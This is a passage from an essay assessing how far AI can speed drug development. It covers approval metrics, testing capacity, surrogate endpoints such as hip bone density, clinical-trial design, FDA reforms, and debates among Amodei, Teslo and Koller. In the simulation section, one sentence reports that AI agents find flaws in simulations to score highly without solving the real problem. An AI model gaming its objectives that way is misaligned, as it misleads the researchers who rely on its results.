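Drug development also became harder, so the law does not show that the new tools were useless. When a good drug's patent expires, cheap copies called generics become available, and any new drug for that disease has to be better. Generics made up about a third of US prescriptions in 1994 and make up over 90% now. Companies therefore moved towards diseases that earlier research had failed to treat.

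The trend has improved somewhat since 2010. The FDA used to approve 20 to 30 new drugs a year and now approves roughly twice as many. Part of the rise comes from drugs for rare diseases, which each help fewer patients. *The endless frontier?* found that failure rates had fallen in most phases for projects that started those phases by 2013, but Chancellor's later figures show failure rates rising again.

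Approvals per dollar is a slow test of AI because a drug approved in 2026 typically began as a discovery project around 2013. A company that adopted AI in 2024 and cut discovery to 18 months would not usually launch the resulting drugs until about 2034. The ratio also divides this year's approvals by this year's spending, even though that spending pays for future drugs. If companies spent 10% more to adopt AI, the ratio would immediately fall by 9%, years before any benefit could appear. Phase 2 success rates would show any effect about four years sooner than launches.

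Drug approvals are a noisy measure of research productivity because there are so few each year. At a true average of 50 a year, chance would move the annual count by up to 14 in either direction in most years. If AI raised the average to 60 and spending stayed constant, analysts would need about nine years of data before the change and nine after it for an 80% chance of detecting the rise. Figures for single companies are even noisier. Schuhmacher and colleagues calculate that Abbott and its successor AbbVie spent $31.3 billion on research from 2006 to 2014 and won one approval. A second approval for the same spending would have halved the cost per drug.

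Counting approvals also gives a COVID-19 vaccine that protects millions of people the same weight as a drug slightly better than its rivals. Healthy years of life gained would be a better measure, but the OECD essay notes that nobody can measure them precisely. Even if approvals per dollar rose, linking the rise to AI would require comparing projects that used AI with similar ones that didn't.

### The minimum an acceleration claim should report

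The table uses invented figures for two groups of similar projects to show what a laboratory or company should publish. Each group had two years, including set-up, and each project could produce at most one confirmed result.

| Figure to report | Usual method | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Projects started, including abandoned ones | 20 | 20 |
| Candidates proposed | 2,000 | 100,000 |
| Candidates tested | 1,000 | 1,000 |
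| Results that a second laboratory confirmed | 10 | 14 |
| Median months from chosen target to confirmed result | 18 | 12 |
| Months of set-up before the first project | 0 | 6 |
| Total cost, including set-up and failures | $10 million | $16.8 million |
| Hours of human work | 40,000 | 30,000 |
| Instruments running in parallel | 4 | 8 |

The report should also define a confirmed result, explain how the researchers chose the comparison projects, and state whether they measured or estimated the comparison figures.

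By these figures, AI raised the number of candidates 50-fold, made successful projects 1.5 times faster after set-up, and raised confirmed results from 5 to 7 a year. The cost per result rose from $1 million to $1.2 million, and results per instrument fell from 2.5 to 1.75. With only 20 projects in each group, luck could easily explain the four extra results.

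## Increasing the capacity to test candidates

AI has made candidates much easier to propose than to test. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) warn in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* that the backlog may move to the laboratory. Researchers who can't test every candidate can choose tests more carefully, automate them, look for quicker measures of success, or try to speed up human trials.

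### Choosing the test most likely to change a decision

An experiment is worth running if its result could change what a team does next. Suppose a team can afford to develop only one of two molecules. It estimates that molecule A has a 60% chance of working and molecule B a 30% chance, and it can pay for one more test before choosing.

| Test | Result | Chance of this result | Revised chance of working | Team develops |
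|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat binding test on A | Good | 80% | A: 65% | A |
| Repeat binding test on A | Poor | 20% | A: 40% | A |
| Tissue-exposure test on B | Good | 25% | B: 90% | B |
| Tissue-exposure test on B | Poor | 75% | B: 10% | A |

A will probably pass its test, but the team would develop A whatever the result, so testing it leaves the chance of success at 60%. B will probably fail its test, but testing it raises the chance of success to 0.25 × 90% + 0.75 × 60%, or 67.5%, because the team would develop B if it passed. If a working molecule is worth $20 million at this stage, the team should pay up to $1.5 million for the test on B and nothing for the test on A.

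This method fails when the estimates are wrong. If a good result meant only a 50% chance for B, the team would switch to the worse molecule a quarter of the time, and the team's chance of success would fall to 57.5%. Tomašev and colleagues want AI agents to weigh costs against expected benefits this way, but accept that it isn't always possible to estimate a project's impact in advance.

Disappointing results help the next project only if someone records them. Suppose chemists attempt a synthesis 100 times at a high temperature and succeed 20 times, then 25 times at a low temperature and succeed 15 times. If they publish only the successes, a model trained on their papers will have 20 high-temperature recipes and 15 low-temperature ones, and will tend to recommend the high temperature. The full record favors the low temperature, which succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 20% for the high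 temperature.

The record also has to include details that seem trivial. *Material discovery is accelerating, but experiments' reproducibility is not*, by aleonescu, reports that the supplier of the ingredients was the largest source of variation in making metal-organic frameworks, which are porous solids that can capture gases. The essay proposes a pilot in which three scientists at each of about ten laboratories would make five simple materials at two scales. Running each combination once would take about 300 syntheses and produce no new material. Few funders or journals reward such work. *AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem* (Channing and Ghosh, 2025) makes the same complaint about datasets, which can stay useful for decades but count for little when universities hire and promote researchers.

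### What robots can run unattended

Ginkgo Bioworks connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to an automated laboratory that makes proteins outside living cells. GPT-5 proposed reaction conditions, the laboratory tested them, and GPT-5 used the measurements to propose the next round. Over six rounds, the project tested more than 36,000 conditions and cut the cost of producing protein by 40%, according to OpenAI's policy paper *Reigniting the Discovery Engine for Tomorrow's Cures* (2026). The result is good evidence that such a loop can work, but it does not show that GPT-5 chose conditions better than an ordinary optimisation program would have.

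The task suits robots because it involves mixing small volumes of liquid and taking the same measurement each time. Much of the work in biology is less repetitive. Jacob Kimmel, who runs the biotechnology company NewLimit, says in Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* that industrial robots struggle with research that requires many small decisions based on faint signals. The article's examples are handling wriggling mouse pups and feeling that an electrode has gone in wrongly. Materials work still needs people to judge doubtful diffraction patterns, as the dispute over the A-Lab showed.

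Automating one testing step adds less capacity than it seems to. Suppose a company can run 1,000 binding tests, 100 cell tests and 10 animal studies a month. If robots let it run 10,000 binding tests, it will still get only 10 animal results a month. The extra binding tests help only if they improve the choice of candidates for the animal studies, which depends on how well binding predicts what happens in animals.

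Investors are paying for automation on a larger scale. Two US start-ups, Lila Sciences and Periodic Labs, are building laboratories in which AI models direct the experiments. Ekin Dogus Cubuk, who worked on GNoME, co-founded Periodic. Confirmed findings will be a better measure of the companies' progress than the number of experiments they run. Robots could also help confirm findings, because they can repeat a synthesis many times while changing one variable.

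### Validating a faster measure of benefit

Neither choosing candidates better nor using robots can speed up a test whose outcome takes years to appear. For example, Teslo reports in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* that a Phase 3 trial of a new drug for osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones, typically enrols 10,000 to 16,000 people, follows them for three to five years and costs $500 million to $1 billion.

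The trials are large because few patients break a bone in a given year. Suppose 3% of patients on an existing drug have a fracture during a three-year trial and a new drug would lower that to 2.25%. Researchers would need about 7,100 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Trials can be smaller if they compare bone density, which researchers can measure in every patient. If the two drugs' average effects on density differ by one percentage point, and patients vary with a standard deviation of three points, about 140 patients in each group are enough.

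A surrogate endpoint is a proxy that a regulator accepts in place of the outcome that matters to patients. On 19 December 2025, the FDA (2025) accepted hip bone density as a surrogate for fractures in trials of osteoporosis drugs for women past menopause.

To justify using bone density as a surrogate for fractures in drug trials, researchers had to show that drugs that raise density more also prevent more fractures. Showing that people with denser bones have fewer fractures was not enough, because a drug might make bones denser but also more brittle. Each trial supplies only about one data point on this relationship, however many patients it enrolls, and computing cannot produce that data point before the trial has run. The SABRE project, a partnership led by three universities, therefore collected data from 52 randomised trials with 160,000 patients, according to FemTech Insider's *FDA Qualifies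 Bone Mineral Density as Surrogate Endpoint for Osteoporosis Drug Trials* (2026).

Approval then took nine years. Hip bone density is still the only surrogate endpoint to qualify through the FDA's programme, according to Institute for Progress' *Proxy Praxis*, which attributes this to scattered trial data, weak incentives and a cumbersome regulatory process. Measuring the endpoint also takes time, because it is the change in density after 24 months (epocrates, *FDA qualifies hip bone density as surrogate endpoint for osteoporosis drug trials*, 2026).

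University of Sheffield's *Breakthrough set to accelerate osteoporosis drug development* presents smaller, faster and cheaper trials as a benefit of using a surrogate, but smaller trials are worse at finding rare harms. If a drug seriously injures one patient in 1,000, a group of 140 has an 87% chance of including no such case, compared with under 0.1% for a group of 7,100.

The company that pays for validation gets little of the benefit, because its rivals can use the result too. Suppose validating a surrogate costs $100 million and would save each of ten companies $50 million. The industry would gain $400 million after costs, but a company that paid alone would lose $50 million. Shaywitz, who credits Scannell with this point, suggests that disease foundations, public funders and industry consortia pay instead. Shaywitz also recalls that colleagues at Merck wanted a lot of validation before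 they would stop a project because of a biomarker (a measurable sign of disease or of a drug's effect), and regulators want far more.

Shorter trials seem to attract investment. According to a 2015 study of cancer research that Teslo cites, the FDA relied on short-term surrogates for about 92% of approvals in blood cancers and about half in solid tumours. Blood cancers also attracted 112% more private research spending. The two groups of diseases differ in other ways, so the surrogates may not explain the whole gap in spending.

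Osteoporosis also shows that good early predictions are not enough. Rats without ovaries lose bone much as women do after menopause, and their responses to drugs predict human responses so well that 83.7% of Phase 3 osteoporosis trials succeed, compared with 57.8% across all diseases. Even so, Teslo counts only two candidates in late-stage development. At the higher success rate, each success takes about 31% fewer Phase 3 trials, but that does not make up for the cost of each trial.

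### Recruiting patients and sharing trials

Much of a trial's length comes from organising it. Deep Phenotype cites a median of about 17 months from approval of a trial's plan to the opening of all its sites, and about 37 days from the last patient's final visit to a finished database. Halving the first would save more than eight months, while halving the second would save less than three weeks. AI can help hospitals find eligible patients and companies choose sites, and OpenAI's paper cites an estimate that such tools could cut the clinical phases by more than 20%. The investor Bijan Salehizadeh told Primack and Rychlewski that AI may mostly speed up statistics, data checks and regulatory writing, and do little for the harder work of site negotiations and enrolment.

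Even with faster recruitment, trials eventually run out of volunteers. If 10,000 people have a disease and 5% will join a trial, the 500 volunteers are enough for only one 300-patient trial at a time, however quickly software finds them. Tomašev and colleagues warn that AI could worsen the shortage by designing treatments for ever narrower groups. If the same disease were split into five equal subtypes, each would have only 100 volunteers.

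A platform trial needs fewer patients than separate trials because it tests several drugs against one shared placebo group. With 150 patients per group, testing five drugs takes 1,500 people in separate trials but 900 in a platform trial. However, an unusual placebo group distorts all five comparisons. FDA guidance from June 2026 covers such trials, according to RAPS's *HHS and FDA propose clinical trial reforms to expedite drug development*.

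An adaptive trial changes course as results arrive, for example by dropping a dose that isn't working. Researchers have to set the rules for these changes in advance. If they checked a useless drug five times and stopped at the first result that passed the usual 5% significance test, they would declare it effective about 14% of the time. The FDA is also trying to see results sooner. ABC News' *FDA set to pilot test real-time tracking of clinical trials* (2026) describes a test of live reporting in two cancer trials run by AstraZeneca and Amgen. Live reporting could shorten the gaps between phases, but patients would still take just as long to respond to treatment.

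### Starting human trials sooner

A US company typically takes more than a year after its first formal meeting with the FDA about a drug to apply to test the drug in people. According to Nguyen's *An Express Lane To Clinical Testing?*, ethics review and contracts often bring the time between that meeting and the start of Phase 1 to two years. The FDA's review of the application accounts for only 30 days of that.

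On 15 September 2026 the FDA (2026) launched a pilot programme to shorten this period. A research institution will advise each company on its application, and FDA staff will review each part as it becomes ready. Nguyen adds that an ethics board will review the trial plan at the same time as the FDA, whereas most boards now wait until the agency has finished. There are no results yet, as the FDA aims to choose the pilot's participants by 18 December.

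The FDA plans to track the quality of applications, the number of trials it puts on hold and the time to the first dose. These figures will be hard to interpret because it is selecting the participants, and well-prepared companies might have been quick anyway. The advisers may also help run the Phase 1 trials, which could give them a reason to favour starting them.

FDA's *America Must Address Early Clinical Development* (2026) reports that Phase 1 trials take up to two years in the United States, compared with nine months in China. Two years is the slow end of the US range, so the usual gap is probably smaller. Officials say their reforms could save as much as 12 months, according to BioSpace's *HHS debuts unprecedented initiative to restore American leadership in clinical trials*. Cutting a full year from a 13.5-year process would bring drugs to market 1.08 times as fast.

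Teslo favours a larger change based on Australia's system, in which an ethics committee approves most early trials. The regulator is only notified, though it can still inspect or halt them. Industry leaders told Teslo informally that sites there start about twice as fast as in the United States. This system has one fewer independent check before the first person takes the drug, so Teslo would keep FDA approval for riskier products such as new gene therapies.

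Faster regulatory review does not guarantee faster development. OpenAI's paper reports that since 1992 the FDA has cut its review time for finished drug applications from 26.6 months to 9.9. Clinical trials nevertheless lengthened from an average of 83.1 months in 2008–2013 to 89.8 in 2014–2018.

### What simulation can replace

A simulation can reduce testing by removing poor candidates before they reach patients. Suppose 6.7% of drugs entering Phase 1 would win approval, and a simulation rejects half of the drugs that would fail and a tenth of those that would succeed. About 11.4% of the remaining drugs would then win approval, and the number of drugs entering trials for each approval would fall from 15 to 9. But 89% of the drugs that passed the simulation would still fail, so the trials would still be necessary.

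Tomašev and colleagues also conclude that simulations should filter candidates, not replace experiments. They add that AI agents are good at finding flaws in a simulation that let them score highly without solving the real problem. Mining old medical records has a different weakness, because it shows which treatments and outcomes occurred together but not whether one caused the other.

Biologists have no equations for simulating the body like those weather forecasters use to simulate the atmosphere, so a model of a disease has to learn from measurements of that disease. Animals are poor substitutes for patients as a source of these measurements. Deep Phenotype cites a study in which the two most widely used mouse models of Alzheimer's disease reproduced only about 30% of the protein changes found in patients.

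A simulation might still supply part of the evidence for approval. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) proposes that developers first test such models against real patients' outcomes, not just against other models. Developers would also show reviewers the models' training data and known failures. This is the same work as validating a surrogate endpoint, and it also depends on completed trials.

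### How far AI can loosen the constraint

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicted in the 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10. In a later interview, quoted by Teslo, Amodei suggested that better drugs would shorten trials greatly, perhaps to a year. Koller's timeline allows nine years from choosing a candidate to launching it. On that schedule, few drugs discovered during a 5-to-10-year period of rapid progress would reach patients before it ended, so the forecast depends on much shorter trials.

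The best argument that trials could be smaller or faster is that some new drugs may have large effects, which are much easier to detect. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, expects many "interventions that work really well out of the blue" and wants regulators to be ready for them. If the osteoporosis drug above prevented 75% of fractures instead of 25%, a three-year trial would need about 570 patients per group instead of 7,100. With 7,100 per group, enough fractures to detect the effect could in principle occur within three months.

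Teslo replies that a drug's chance of success and the speed of its trial are separate. The example shows that they are partly linked, because a trial of a drug with a larger effect needs fewer patients or less time. But bone takes longer than three months to rebuild, and a three-month trial could not show whether the benefit lasts or whether harm appears in the second year. Amodei's argument is therefore stronger for diseases in which patients improve quickly than for slow ones such as Alzheimer's. It also depends on AI finding drugs with very large effects. Zasocitinib has a large effect on psoriasis, but people chose the target it acts on.

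In its policy paper, OpenAI is optimistic about cures but agrees with critics on much. It calls trials the longest, most expensive part of developing a treatment and the part most likely to fail, and warns that AI's gains will stall unless the United States builds more capacity for laboratory tests, manufacturing and trials. As evidence of progress, the paper reports that about 200,000 people a week use ChatGPT for advanced work in the life sciences, three-quarters of them to find and compare papers. Those figures measure demand for ChatGPT, not the number of treatments it has helped to validate.

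Koller doubts that the knowledge needed for cures exists yet. AI has become good at designing a molecule for a given target, but the target is often the wrong one. Koller's company, insitro, describes this as "better keys" for the "wrong locks". Biologists have measured too little of human disease to know which targets matter. Deep Phenotype estimates that switching off each of the roughly 19,400 human protein-coding genes in each of several hundred cell types would take about 10 million experiments. It also estimates that existing data fall short by a factor of about 1,000.

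The 1,000-fold shortfall may be too high an estimate. It compares 10 million combinations of gene and cell type with about 10,000 genes or drugs tested, without counting the different cell types used in those tests. The largest recent dataset, X-Atlas/Pisces, covers 16 cell types or states. If it includes nearly every gene in all 16, it supplies about 300,000 combinations, and the shortfall is closer to 30-fold. But Koller's larger point still holds, because disease, dose and time would further multiply the number of experiments, and most of the cells tested so far come from laboratory lines rather than patients.

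Optimists can answer that medicine does not need a full explanation. Semafor predicts that future treatments will come from finding patterns in huge sets of measurements, without a human-like understanding of the biology. The blog Nintil suggests trying a million changes on diseased cells and keeping whatever makes them healthier. Shaywitz agrees that a reliable pattern could be useful before anyone can explain it, and Koller accepts that drug developers need only models of particular diseases, not of all biology. But it is hard to establish that a pattern in cells holds in patients. Recursion's REC-994 looked promising in cells but produced no lasting benefit in people.

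According to Shaywitz, Scannell objects that feeding AI data from poor biological models produces wrong answers faster. This follows from Scannell and Bosley's calculation that screening a thousand times as many candidates achieves almost nothing when a test barely predicts the outcome. The same calculation implies that AI would be very valuable if it could improve the tests, which is the optimists' best reply. AI might do this by finding biomarkers in pooled trial data, but researchers would still have to check them against patient outcomes.

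Amodei and Teslo both want better endpoints, but they disagree about what else should change. Amodei wants regulators to approve very effective drugs on less evidence. Teslo wants more and faster early trials, because AI models can't learn how drugs behave in people without human data. If a company waited for the results of each early trial before designing its next drug, it could complete three trials in six years if each took two years, or eight if each took nine months.
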